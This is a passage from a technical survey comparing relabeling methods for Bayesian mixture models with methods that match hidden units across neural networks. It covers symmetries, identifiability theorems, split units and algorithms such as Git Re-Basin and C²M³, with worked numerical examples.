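### What the methods assume

All the draws come from one posterior, so row 12 of every table of classification probabilities refers to the same observation. When a sampler varies the number of components, Papastamoulis and Iliopoulos group the draws by that number and apply ECR to each group separately.

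Renumbering the components must also leave the posterior exactly unchanged, or rearranging the draws would distort the results. In a factor model, sign flips and rotations must meet the same requirement.

Methods that return a permutation also assume that each component has exactly one counterpart in every draw. This assumption fails when a component is empty, or when one component covers data that two components cover in other draws. The differences between components must also be larger than the variation of a single component from draw to draw, at least in the quantities the method compares. Otherwise, the best-scoring permutation may reflect chance more than any real correspondence. Probabilistic relabeling can reveal such cases, but it is still limited to permutations.

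Finally, the reference has to be representative of the draws being relabeled. A pivot from one explanation of the data works poorly for relabeling draws from another, and an average over several explanations may not resemble any of them.

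## What theory allows to be recovered

A relabeling algorithm can only find a correspondence that exists. For hidden units, that depends partly on whether two networks that compute the same function must have the same units, a question mathematicians have studied since the early 1990s. The answer is mostly yes for networks with no more units than they need, but no for wider networks, which probably include most of those in use.

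### Symmetries of mixtures and networks

If the components of a Gaussian mixture are all distinct and all have positive weight, renumbering them is the mixture's only symmetry. Neural network layers have additional symmetries, which depend on the activation function.

Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), changing the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights and bias changes the sign of its output. Changing the signs of its outgoing weights too cancels this, so the unit's contribution is unchanged.

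A ReLU unit can't change sign in this way, but it can change scale. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number multiplies its activation by that number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number cancels the effect. The earlier unit with incoming weight 2, bias −1 and outgoing weight 3 could instead have the values 20, −10 and 0.3. For the input 2, its activation would be 30 instead of 3, but its contribution would still be 9. The two versions look like very different units when their raw weights are compared, so a matching program has to bring ReLU units to a common scale first.

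Training often does part of this already. Many training runs add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior centered at zero. Let $A$ be the sum of squares of a unit's incoming weights and bias, and $B$ the sum of squares of its outgoing weights. Rescaling by $s$ changes the unit's penalty to $s^2A+B/s^2$, which is smallest when the two terms are equal. For the unit above, $A=5$ and $B=9$, and the best rescaling ($s\approx1.16$) lowers the penalty from 14 to 13.4. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, point out that the Gaussian prior therefore breaks the rescaling symmetry, although the network's function still has it. The prior keeps the renumbering symmetry, because renumbering units doesn't change the penalty.

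If a layer has no nonlinear function, its units can also be rotated, like the factors in a factor model. Kobialka and colleagues illustrate this with a linear network that multiplies its input by $\sum_m w_{1,m}w_{2,m}$, the inner product of the incoming and outgoing weights. With two units, incoming weights (1, 0) and outgoing weights (1, 0) give a factor of 1, all of it from the first unit. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees turns each into (0.71, 0.71). The factor is still 1, but each unit now contributes half of it. Both versions fit any data equally well and have the same density under the Gaussian prior.

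Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain both kinds of parts. Each hidden unit in their feed-forward (MLP) layers passes through a nonlinear function separately, so these layers have a fixed basis and a unit can keep its identity. The residual stream, the vector of activations that every layer reads from and adds to, has no fixed basis. With a common type of normalization, one can rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it to compensate, without changing the output. Attention heads, which move information between words, compare vectors by their inner products, so those vectors can also be rotated together, within limits that some position encodings impose.

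| Part | Changes that preserve the output | What matching has to allow for |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture components | Renumbering | Order only |
| tanh units | Renumbering, sign flips | Both signs for each pair |
| ReLU units | Renumbering, positive rescaling | Differences in scale |
| Gated feed-forward units | Renumbering, rescaling by a positive or negative factor | Scale and sign |
| Residual stream, vectors inside attention heads | Rotation | Single coordinates have no identity of their own |

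The gated units in the table are those with two sets of incoming weights. Such a unit multiplies a nonlinear function of one weighted sum by a second weighted sum. Multiplying the weights of the second sum by any nonzero factor, including −1, and dividing the outgoing weights by the same factor therefore leaves the network's output unchanged.

### When the function determines the units

Robert Hecht-Nielsen asked whether renumbering and sign flips are the only ways for two tanh networks to produce the same output. Héctor Sussmann answered this in 1992 for networks with one hidden layer. His theorem excludes networks with redundant units, and Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, lists the four ways in which redundancy can arise:

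- A unit has an outgoing weight of zero, so it contributes nothing.
- A unit has incoming weights of zero, so it contributes a constant that the output bias could supply.
- Two units have the same incoming weights and bias.
- Two units have exactly opposite incoming weights and biases.

A network with none of these defects is irreducible, meaning no network with fewer units computes the same function. Sussmann proved that two irreducible networks of this type compute the same function only if renumbering units and flipping signs turns one into the other. For such a pair, finding the right permutation recovers every unit exactly.

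Trained networks may not meet the irreducibility condition. Randomly chosen weights meet it with probability 1, but Farrugia-Roberts points out that trained weights are not chosen at random, and that training may favor solutions simple enough for fewer units to compute.

Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993) showed in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* that, for tanh networks with any number of layers, the only analytic (very smooth) transformations of the weight space that preserve every network's output are combinations of renumbering and sign flips. They also showed that a search for good weights can stay inside a wedge-shaped region that takes up a minute fraction of the space, because every solution has a copy there. Restricting the search to this region is the network version of an ordering constraint. One later method flips signs where needed to make each unit's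 bias positive and then sorts the units by bias, so it has the same weakness as sorting mixture components by their means.

*Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, by Fefferman and Markel, extends the uniqueness theorem to deep tanh networks. The proof extends the output to complex inputs, where tanh becomes infinite at evenly spaced points. Each unit in the first hidden layer produces a row of these points, whose spacing and position determine the unit's weight and bias up to sign. The points produced by a later layer cluster around those of the layer before it, so the whole network can be recovered layer by layer, including the number of layers and units. The theorem requires all weights and biases to be nonzero and the biases within a layer to differ in absolute value. Ratios between weights also cannot equal certain simple fractions. Almost all networks meet these conditions,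 but the proof assumes exact knowledge of the output for every input.

In a ReLU network, the bends in the output provide information about the hidden units. The earlier two-unit network computes 3·max(0, 2x − 1) − max(0, 4 − x), which is a line with bends at 0.5 and 4. At 0.5 the slope rises by 6, which is the first unit's outgoing weight times the absolute value of its incoming weight. At 4 the slope falls by 1, which gives the same product for the second unit, −1. A bend alone doesn't show on which side of it the unit is active, but only one of the four combinations of sides gives this network's slope of 1 to the left of both bends.

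With several inputs, a first-layer unit bends the function along a flat boundary instead of at a point. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2021), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, use these boundaries to identify one layer after another. They prove that two networks of the same shape that agree on a region of inputs have the same weights up to renumbering and positive rescaling, provided that both networks meet four conditions in every hidden layer:

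- The units' incoming weight vectors are linearly independent, which also means that the layer has no more units than the one before it.
- Each unit switches between active and inactive somewhere inside the region that the inputs reach.
- The switch has an effect on the output, so later layers don't hide it.
- The bends created by later layers never fill a complete flat boundary, which could be mistaken for one created by this layer.

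They give an example of what can go wrong without the first condition. A network has two inputs and three ReLU units with incoming weights (0, 2), (1, −1) and (−1, −1), no biases, and outgoing weights of 1. For the input (3, 1), the weighted sums are 2, 2 and −4, so the first two units are active and the output is 4. If the sign of every incoming weight is reversed, the sums become −2, −2 and 4, so only the third unit is active, but the output is still 4. The two networks agree on every other input too, because the three incoming weight vectors add up to zero. However, no renumbering or positive rescaling of the units turns one network into the other. An interpretability researcher who examined this input would attribute the output to the first two units in one network and to the third unit in the other.

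The first condition matters in practice because the feed-forward layers of language models usually have several times as many units as inputs. A layer that fails it doesn't necessarily have several versions, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (Stock and Gribonval, 2021) gives necessary and sufficient conditions, but only for shallow networks, and none of the theorems here covers a full transformer.

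Bona-Pellissier and colleagues mention interpretability as one reason for their work. They argue that an account of what a layer does is more meaningful if no other set of weights could have produced the network's function.

### Units that share one job

Networks usually have more units than are needed to represent their function. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) studies what the extra units do in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, no biases and a Gaussian prior.

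A unit with incoming and outgoing weights (1, 1) contributes $x$ for a positive input $x$. Two units with weights (0.6, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.8) contribute 0.36$x$ and 0.64$x$, which also add up to $x$. The sum of the squared weights is 2 for the single unit and 0.72 + 1.28 = 2 for the pair. The single unit and the pair therefore fit the data equally well and have the same penalty, and the same is true of every other split into shares that add up to 1.

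Suppose one network has the units (1, 1) and (0, 0), and another has (0.6, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.8). They compute the same function, but no permutation turns one into the other. The best one-to-one matching pairs (1, 1) with (0.8, 0.8) and (0, 0) with (0.6, 0.6), so a unit that contributes 36% of the output is matched with one that contributes nothing. Averaging the matched weights gives (0.9, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.3), which together contribute 0.81$x$ + 0.09$x$ = 0.90$x$, 10% less than either original network.

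Two networks of the same size can also differ in which units they split. Suppose a function needs two units, P and Q, and both networks have three. The first network splits P and the second splits Q. One-to-one matching must then pair a piece of P with an unrelated piece of Q. Best-match pairing avoids this by allowing both pieces of P to be matched to the same unit.

In general, if $k$ units share the job of a needed unit with incoming weights $w^*$ and outgoing weight $a^*$, unit $m$ has

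$$w_m=\sqrt{c_m}\,w^*,\qquad a_m=\sqrt{c_m}\,a^*,\qquad c_1+\dots+c_k=1.$$

The shares $c_m$ are never negative. With unlimited data, the posterior settles on the right function, but the shares stay random. With $p$ inputs, they follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for proportions that add up to 1. Its density is proportional to

$$\prod_{m=1}^{k}c_m^{\alpha-1},\qquad \alpha=\frac{p+1}{2}.$$

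Kobialka and colleagues derived this law. All the divisions fit equally well and have the same penalty, so the probability of each depends on how many weight settings lie close to it. A unit has $p+1$ weights, and more settings lie close to a unit with large weights than to one with small weights. This difference grows with $p$. With one input, all divisions between two units are equally likely. With five inputs, each unit's share averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.19. If the law held for a layer with 4,096 inputs, the standard deviation would be below 0.01, so the two units would be almost exact duplicates and there would be little point in distinguishing them.

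Rügamer's proof that splitting is the only possibility seems to need a stronger assumption than he states. He assumes that no needed unit is superfluous, that the units' activations are linearly independent, and that no two units have parallel incoming weights. The three-unit example above meets all three assumptions. Reversing its incoming weights changes neither the output nor the penalty, yet the result is not a split of the original units. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues rule this out by requiring the incoming weight vectors to be linearly independent. Rügamer's experiments can satisfy that requirement because they use five needed units and five inputs.

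For these experiments, he generated between 64 and 16,384 data points from a network with five hidden units and fitted networks with 5, 10, 20 and 40 units. He started each MCMC chain from a separately trained network and kept 1,000 draws per chain.

At width 5, the predictions converged to the true function as the data grew. The variance of the weights shrank to zero within a single copy but stayed constant across all the renumbered copies. Only the numbering of the hidden units remained uncertain, which is the ideal case for relabeling.

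He then looked for changes of numbering within a chain by matching each draw to the one before it with the Hungarian algorithm, using the angles between incoming weight vectors. In every setting, the expected number of changes per chain was below one. His theory predicts no changes at all for samplers that move in small, smooth steps and treat all units alike, because two units can only trade numbers by passing through a point where they are interchangeable, and a chain almost never hits such a point exactly. The main sampler in the experiments doesn't strictly satisfy these assumptions but behaved much the same. (The paper's text and the caption of its plot disagree on whether more data makes changes rarer.)

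So label switching between draws, which relabeling was designed to undo, hardly occurs in these networks. The numbering differs between chains because each chain takes it from its own starting network. In Jasra and colleagues' four-component mixture, the copies that the sampler never visited contained nothing new, but in a network with spare units, another chain may divide the jobs differently. Ignoring numbering, ten units can be distributed over five jobs in 126 ways, from two units per job to six on one job and one on each of the others, and 40 units can be distributed in 82,251 ways. When the group sizes differ between two networks, every one-to-one matching pairs at least one unit with a unit that does a different job.

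To check the Dirichlet law, Rügamer assigned each unit to whichever of the five true units had the most similar direction. This is best-match pairing with the true network as the pivot. The shares closely followed the predicted distribution for groups of 2 to 14 units. The test supports the law, but it used the true units as a pivot, and these are unknown when matching two trained language models.

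Splitting can also cause errors in methods that treat weights one at a time. Elastic weight consolidation protects the weights that mattered for an old task while a network learns a new one. In a network with 20 units where five would have been enough, Rügamer found that the standard version inflated the importance of groups of equivalent units about sevenfold. Correcting for this lowered the error on the new task by about 0.125. In another test, at width 40, uncertainty about the weights barely changed as the data grew from 64 to 16,384 points, although the function had converged well before the end. Monitoring only the weights would therefore have suggested that the network was learning almost nothing from the data.

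The results cover networks with one hidden layer, and Rügamer expects deeper networks to have further kinds of redundancy. A different prior would also change the distribution of the shares. For example, a penalty on the unsquared length of each unit's weight vector would be 1.41 for the undivided unit (1, 1) and 1.98 for the pair (0.6, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.8), so it would favor the undivided unit.

Redundant units also make the numbering of units less stable. Suppose a tanh network has one unit whose weights are all zero. We can copy another unit's incoming weights and bias to it without changing the output, because its outgoing weight is zero. We can then gradually shift the outgoing weight from the old unit to the new one, and finally set the old unit's remaining weights to zero. A unit with a different number now does the same computation, and the network's output never changed. Farrugia-Roberts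 uses this maneuver to show that, if a network has at least one redundant unit, continuous paths connect all the parameter settings that compute the same function. If half the units are redundant, seven straight segments are always enough to connect any two of these settings.

Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, prove a similar result for multilayer networks. If a network of minimal width reaches zero error only at isolated points that are permutations of one another, adding one unit to each layer joins them into a single connected set. Without spare units, every path between two numberings may pass through networks with higher error. Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019), in *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles*, construct paths on which two units become identical and then trade places.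 A network with spare units may not belong to one definite copy, unlike a draw from a mixture with distinct components.

### Spare components in mixtures

Mixtures can have the same problem. If the data come from three components and the analyst fits four, the fourth can have zero weight and arbitrary parameters, or it can duplicate one of the others and take some of its weight. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) describes the second case, which closely resembles a split unit in a neural network.

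Rousseau and Mengersen, in *Asymptotic behaviour of the posterior distribution in overfitted mixture models*, proved that the prior on the weights can decide between the two outcomes. Suppose this prior is proportional to

$$w_1^{e_1-1}\,w_2^{e_2-1}\cdots w_K^{e_K-1},$$

and each component has $d$ free parameters. Under fairly general conditions, if every $e_k$ is below $d/2$, the spare components empty as the data grow, and their total weight shrinks at a rate of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. If every $e_k$ is above $d/2$, the spare components keep substantial weight and two or more components tend to merge.

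A one-dimensional Gaussian component has a mean and a variance, so $d=2$ and the threshold is 1. Setting every $e_k$ to 0.5 empties the spare components, and setting every $e_k$ to 5 produces duplicates. The uniform prior, an obvious choice for an analyst with no opinion about the weights, has $e_k=1$, which is on the threshold. Rousseau and Mengersen have no definite result for that case but conjecture that the posterior has no stable limit.

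Both outcomes break the one-to-one correspondence that relabeling methods assume. Van Havre, White and colleagues (2015), in *Overfitting Bayesian Mixture Models with an Unknown Number of Components*, prefer empty components, because an analyst can count the nonempty ones and relabel only those. They choose a prior with $e_k$ very close to zero. That prior alone would leave the sampler stuck in isolated regions, so they run up to 30 chains with values of $e_k$ from 30 down to almost zero and let neighboring chains exchange draws.

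Mixture analysts can therefore choose a prior that concentrates each job in one component, and then relabel. Standard network training lacks this option because the usual penalty on squared weights, whatever its strength, is the same for every division of a job. With more than one input, the Dirichlet law even makes it unlikely that a unit in a group has a share near zero, so spare units under a Gaussian prior behave like spare components under a prior with large $e_k$.

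### Are two training runs copies of one solution?

Relabeling assumes that the draws are essentially copies of one solution in different orders. Rügamer shows that this is true for a network of exactly the right width, with a Gaussian prior and unlimited data, where the posterior consists only of the $M!$ orderings of one set of $M$ units. Separately trained networks would also be reorderings of one solution if every run found the best solution.

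Networks of exact width have no spare units for splitting, but in practice training often left them with a worse function. With 1,024 data points, the networks Rügamer trained at width 5 had an average error of 0.244 with a spread of 0.061. At width 10, the average was 0.205 and the spread only 0.001. The wider networks reached nearly the same error every time, but a function could be divided among their units in many ways. Extra width therefore seems to make the functions more alike while making a one-to-one correspondence between units less likely. This is one small experiment, and equal errors don't prove that two functions are equal, but both effects fit the theory.

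Two runs can also learn different functions because a training set fixes the desired output at only a finite number of inputs, and a flexible network can do almost anything between them. The theorem of Bona-Pellissier and colleagues requires two networks to agree on a whole region, and even perfect agreement on a million training examples doesn't establish that. Theiss and colleagues found that random starts can also lead to different functions on a task as simple as XOR.

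Two networks can compute almost the same function without having similar weights. Three ReLU units can produce a triangular spike 0.01 high and 0.0002 wide. Adding the spike to a network changes its output by at most 0.01, but the spike has slopes of 100 and −100, so the three units need large weights. Making the spike lower and steeper brings the two functions as close together as one likes while the weights grow without limit. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a proof of this for networks of any depth with at least three units in the first hidden layer. For some shallow ReLU networks without biases, the weights are guaranteed to be similar if the functions are close in both value and slope. Whether this holds for deep ReLU networks was still largely an open question when Bona-Pellissier and colleagues wrote.

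Extra width also weakens the evidence in the weights. Kobialka and colleagues found that the posterior distribution of a single weight looks more like its prior as a network gets wider. In their linear example, the covariance between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights is the slope of the function divided by the number of units. With 100 units, each unit reflects only a hundredth of what the network has learned, and the rest of the variation in its weights comes from the prior.

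Part of the premise is easy to test. Renumbering, sign flips and rescaling never change a network's output, so if two networks give different outputs for the same input, beyond rounding error, no relabeling can turn one into the other. Most pairs of separately trained networks will fail this test. The theorems neither guarantee nor rule out matching units in such pairs, so how often single units recur has to be measured by experiment.

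Even if the networks pass, the theorems guarantee a partner for every unit only if there are no spare units. When units are split, two networks share the direction of each needed unit's incoming weights and the total contribution of all the units with that direction. In the example, the products of incoming and outgoing weight are 0.36 and 0.64, which add up to 1, the product for the undivided unit. Like the probability that two observations belong to the same component, this total doesn't depend on how the units are numbered. It also doesn't depend on how the contribution is split among them. To recover the total, a method has to group units by direction and allow the groups to differ in size, which a permutation cannot do.

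## Matching algorithms for hidden units, and tests with a known answer

Several groups have written programs that match the hidden units of two or more networks, mostly to average the networks' weights. Some of these programs solve exactly the same problem as a relabeling method for mixtures. Others only loosely resemble one, because a deep network has many layers to renumber and some of its units may have no match in another network.

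### Weight matching and activation matching

Weight matching pairs units that have similar weights. For networks with one hidden layer, let $u_k$ be the list of all the numbers that belong to unit $k$ in a reference network: its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. Let $v_k$ be the same list for unit $k$ in a second network. Weight matching chooses the permutation $\tau$ that maximizes

$$\sum_k u_k\cdot v_{\tau(k)}.$$

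*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) derives this sum by minimizing the Euclidean distance between the second network's weights and the reference network's. With one hidden layer, this is exactly pivotal reordering, with the reference network as the pivot and weights in place of component parameters. Both methods share a weakness, because they compare the parameters of empty mixture components, or the incoming weights of hidden units whose outgoing weights are zero, even though these values are arbitrary. Mixture analysts usually pick a draw with high posterior probability as the pivot, while the reference network is often just one of the training runs.

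Activation matching ignores the weights and compares what the units do. It runs both networks on the same inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, records the activation $z_k(x_i)$ of every unit on every input, and chooses the permutation that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k}\left(z^{A}_{k}(x_i)-z^{B}_{\tau(k)}(x_i)\right)^2 .$$

The activations form a table with one row per input and one column per unit, like the classification probabilities in Stephens's algorithm, and both methods reorder the columns to make two tables agree. But the methods differ in three ways. Classification probabilities add up to 1 in each row, so one component's probability can rise only if another's falls, whereas any number of hidden units can be active on the same input. Stephens's algorithm also compares each draw with a running average, while activation matching uses one fixed network as the reference. Finally, the observations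 in a mixture are the data that produced the posterior, but someone has to choose the inputs for a network, and two units that agree on those inputs may behave differently on others.

A common variant maximizes the correlation between paired units instead. This removes differences in scale, so a ReLU unit whose incoming weights and bias are multiplied by ten still correlates perfectly with the original. Ainsworth and colleagues found that the two variants worked equally well.

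*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) represents each ReLU unit by the set of sample inputs that activate it. The dissimilarity of two units is the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the number of inputs that activate both to the number that activate at least one. If inputs 1, 2 and 3 activate one unit and inputs 2, 3 and 4 activate another, the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the pairing with the smallest total distance. The method resembles ECR, which compares allocations, and is even closer to Puolamäki and Kaski's use of rows of ones and zeros to describe components. Rescaling a unit by a positive factor doesn't change its set, but the set omits how strongly each input activates the unit.

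A third method by Ainsworth and colleagues searches for the permutation that minimizes the error of the two networks' average. No relabeling method described earlier does this, although Sperrin and colleagues scored relabelings in a similar way, by building a mixture from the averaged parameters. The search starts from the result of weight matching and takes far more computing time.

### A partner for every unit

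All of these methods end with an assignment problem, which always has a solution. The table gives invented similarities between the three units of network A and the three units of network B.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The best one-to-one matching pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 0.90 + 0.93 + 0.15 = 1.98. The next best total is 1.40, so the solution is not close to a tie. But A3 doesn't resemble any unit in network B, and the program pairs it with B3 only because B3 is left over. Someone who had interpreted A3 and looked up its partner would apply the interpretation to an unrelated unit.

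A1 is also not matched to its most similar counterpart. B1 is slightly more similar to A1 than B2 is, but B1 goes to A2, which would lose more similarity if it were matched to another unit. If A1 and A2 are two parts of what is a single unit in network B, both correspond to B1, and pairing A1 with B2 is a mistake.

Best-match pairing matches both A1 and A2 to B1, but it still pairs A3 with B2, at 0.20. The result also depends on which network it starts from. Starting from network B, the best match for both B1 and B2 is A1.

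The simplest remedy is to reject pairs whose similarity is below a threshold. We can also apply the threshold during the matching by adding an option to leave a unit unmatched, though we still have to justify the value we give this option. If the value is 0.4, the best solution keeps the first two pairs, leaves A3 unmatched, and scores 0.90 + 0.93 + 0.40 = 2.23.

### How one layer's numbering affects the next

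A mixture has one set of labels, so each draw needs one permutation. A deep network needs one for every hidden layer. With two hidden layers, let $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$ be the matrices of weights leading into the first hidden layer, into the second, and into the output. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the matrices that renumber the two hidden layers. Leaving out the biases, weight matching maximizes

$$\langle W_1^A,\,P_1W_1^B\rangle+\langle W_2^A,\,P_2W_2^BP_1^{\top}\rangle+\langle W_3^A,\,W_3^BP_2^{\top}\rangle,$$

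where the angle brackets mean multiplying corresponding entries and adding up the results. The middle term contains both permutations. A weight in $W_2$ connects a unit in the first layer to a unit in the second, so we can't say which weights to compare until we have numbered both layers. The value of a pair in one layer then depends on the pairs in the other, so this is no longer an assignment problem.

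Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard with two or more hidden layers, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their algorithm goes through the hidden layers in random order and finds the best permutation for each while holding the others fixed, which is an ordinary assignment problem. It repeats this until nothing changes. The algorithm must stop because every change raises the total and there are finitely many permutations, but like Stephens's algorithm, it may stop at a solution that is only locally best.

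An example from the same paper shows why one pass is not enough. Two networks without nonlinear functions have one input, two hidden layers of two units each, and one output. With a small constant in the example set to 0.01, the weights are:

| Network | Into the first layer | Within the first pair of units | Within the second pair of units | Into the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 1.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 and 0 |
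| B | 1 and 1.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |

The middle columns give the weight from the first unit of one hidden layer to the first unit of the next, and from the second unit to the second. All other weights between the hidden layers are zero. Network A computes $x$ through its first units, and network B computes $1.01x$ through its second units. The right matching therefore swaps the two units in each hidden layer of B.

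A method that compares only the incoming weights of the first layer finds them identical and keeps the order. If it keeps the order of the second layer too, the average of the two networks computes about $0.505x$, half of what it should. Weight matching also keeps the order when it first updates the first layer, because keeping the order scores 2.03 and swapping scores 2.02. In the second layer, swapping scores 1 and keeping the order scores 0.01, so it swaps. When it returns to the first layer, swapping scores 3.02 and keeping the order scores 2.02, so it now swaps that layer too. The average of the matched networks is then $1.005x$.

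The order of the visits can matter in real networks. Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues (2024), in *$C^2M^3$*, ran the algorithm with different random orders and found that the accuracy of the averaged network varied by up to 10%. The algorithm must therefore have matched the units of the same two networks differently depending on the order. An interpretability researcher would not notice this from a single run, so it makes sense to run the algorithm several times and distrust pairs that change.

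Activation matching avoids the problem because renumbering the units in one layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the activations in any other layer. Each layer is therefore a separate assignment problem that can be solved exactly. However, the method needs suitable inputs.

All of these methods compare only units in the same layer. Ainsworth and colleagues construct two small networks that classify points by whether the first coordinate is negative and the second is positive. One network checks the second coordinate in its first layer and the first coordinate in its second layer, and the other checks them in the opposite order. Both classify every point correctly, but the units that do the same job are in different layers, so no permutation within a layer can pair them. The networks are artificial, and Ainsworth and colleagues suggest that ordinary training avoids such pairs.

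Renumbering hidden units must also leave the network's function unchanged, just as relabeling mixture components must leave the posterior unchanged. Most parts of current architectures meet this condition, but group normalization does not, because it rescales units in groups formed by their index.

### Three or more networks

Matching three networks in pairs can produce contradictions, even with one hidden layer and an exact solution for every pair. Suppose each network has two units with the incoming weights below, and all outgoing weights are equal.

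| Network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (−3, −1) |
| B | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| C | (−1, 2) | (1, −2) |

The product of A1 and B1 is 3·1 + 1·2 = 5, and the product of A1 and B2 is −5, so A1 goes with B1. B1 goes with C1, because their product is 3. But the product of A1 and C1 is −1, and the product of A1 and C2 is 1, so A1 goes with C2. Following the matches from A1 to B1 to C1 and back to network A leads to A2 instead of A1. If the same unit is supposed to exist in all three networks, these matchings cannot all be right.

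Crisostomi and colleagues found this in trained networks. They matched three networks in pairs using the method of Ainsworth and colleagues, then renumbered the hidden units of each network by applying in turn the matchings from the first network to the second, from the second to the third, and from the third back to the first. Each network should have returned to its original weights, but ended up at a distance of about 41 from them, in a different low-error region.

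Mixture analysts rarely face such contradictions, because relabeling methods compare every draw with one pivot or one average. Matching every network to a single reference network helps in the same way. Gupta, Biggs and colleagues (2026), in *DeepWeightFlow*, align sets of 100 trained networks this way and use them to train a model that generates new networks. They found that the alignment helps with very large networks but offers little benefit for moderate-sized ones.

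However, the result depends on the reference. In the example, using B as the reference keeps the numbering of all three networks, and the products of all the pairs add up to 14. Using A reverses network C, and the total falls to 6. Using C gives a total of −2. Crisostomi and colleagues tried each of five image classifiers as the reference and averaged the matched networks. One choice reduced accuracy to 65%, while others did much better.

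Their own method, $C^2M^3$, gives every network a permutation into a shared numbering that they call the universe. To get from network A to network B, a program goes from A to the universe and from there to B, so every round trip leads back to the start. The method looks for permutations $\pi_p$ that maximize the similarity of all pairs of renumbered networks,

$$\sum_{p\neq q}\pi_p(\Theta_p)\cdot\pi_q(\Theta_q),$$

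where $\Theta_p$ contains all the weights of network $p$. Renumbering doesn't change the length of a weight vector, so this is equivalent to minimizing the sum of squared distances between the renumbered networks and their average. The objective is therefore the one behind relabeling methods that repeatedly match parameters to a centroid, such as the method of Celeux. In the example, it selects the numbering with the total of 14.

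$C^2M^3$ searches differently from the mixture algorithms. It allows fractional matchings at intermediate steps and adjusts all layers together, so its result doesn't depend on a random order of layers. MergeMany, an earlier method by Ainsworth and colleagues, is closer to the mixture algorithms. It repeatedly averages a random subset of the networks and matches the rest to that average. Neither method is guaranteed to find the best solution in deep networks. The iterative versions of ECR that Papastamoulis describes correspond less closely to weight matching, which has no equivalent of their allocations.

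Crisostomi and colleagues mapped five image classifiers to the universe and found that the cosine similarity of their weights tripled. This suggests that arbitrary numbering accounts for part of the apparent difference between networks. But the method searches for permutations that make the weights similar, so it would raise the similarity somewhat even for unrelated networks. Consistency doesn't prove that the units truly correspond either, because matching through the universe guarantees consistency for any networks, even ones that share no units.

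### Soft matching

Soft matching divides a unit among several partners. Each unit of network A has some amount of mass to send to the units of network B, and the program decides how much of it, $T_{jk}$, goes from unit $j$ to unit $k$. This is an optimal transport problem, named after the task of moving goods at the lowest cost. A common version maximizes

$$\sum_{j,k}T_{jk}\,s_{jk}\;-\;\varepsilon\sum_{j,k}T_{jk}\log T_{jk},$$

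where $s_{jk}$ is the similarity of the two units, and the row and column sums of $T$ equal the masses of the units. The second term rewards spreading the mass, and $\varepsilon$ controls how much. Singh and Jaggi applied optimal transport to the merging of networks in 2020. Ainsworth and colleagues note that, with this second term removed and equal masses for all units, their activation-based version reduces to ordinary activation matching.

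Probabilistic relabeling also divides each component among several labels, so the two methods produce tables of the same form. In probabilistic relabeling, the model and the data determine the split, while in soft matching it also depends on $\varepsilon$. Suppose two networks have two units each, and the paired units have a similarity of 0.9 if we keep the order and 0.8 if we swap it. If each unit has mass 1 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, soft matching sends 73% of each unit to its more similar partner. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ it sends more than 99.99%, and with $\varepsilon=1$ only 52%. The shares in soft matching therefore shouldn't be read as probabilities that two units correspond.

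With three or more units, probabilistic relabeling also gives more information than a transport table, because it assigns a probability to every complete permutation, while the table records only pairs. A table for three components with every entry equal to 1/3 could come from six equally likely permutations, or from only the three that shift every label by the same number of places, each equally likely.

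If units may have different masses, soft matching can represent split units, unlike one-to-one matching or probabilistic relabeling, which considers only permutations. In the earlier example, one network has a unit that contributes $x$ and a unit that contributes nothing, while the other has two units that contribute 0.36$x$ and 0.64$x$. If we set each unit's mass to its share of $x$, the only possible transport sends 0.36 and 0.64 from the undivided unit to the two pieces, which is the right correspondence. In a trained network, though, a unit's contribution usually varies with the input, so its mass is harder to define.

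### Letting units stay unmatched

*Bayesian Nonparametric Federated Learning of Neural Networks* (Yurochkin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) introduced a matching method that does not assume every unit has a partner. In federated learning, several organizations train networks on private data and share only the weights. Since their data may differ, one network can have units with no partner in another.

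The method assumes an unlimited collection of global units, each with its own probability of appearing in a network. Each local network contains some of these units, with noisy copies of their weights. The program searches for the global units, and the assignment of local units to them, that have the highest posterior probability. It takes one network at a time and uses the Hungarian algorithm to assign each of its units to an existing global unit or a new one. It repeats this with another randomly chosen network until the assignments converge.

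When the prior on the weights is very broad, the cost in the paper reduces to a simple rule. Let $v$ be the weights of a unit in one of $J$ networks, and let $\bar u$ be the average weights of the $m$ units from other networks that already belong to a global unit. If no other unit competes for the same place, $v$ joins that global unit instead of starting the first new one when

$$\frac{m}{m+1}\cdot\frac{\|v-\bar u\|^2}{\sigma^2}\;<\;2\log\frac{m\,J}{\gamma_0\,(J-m)}.$$

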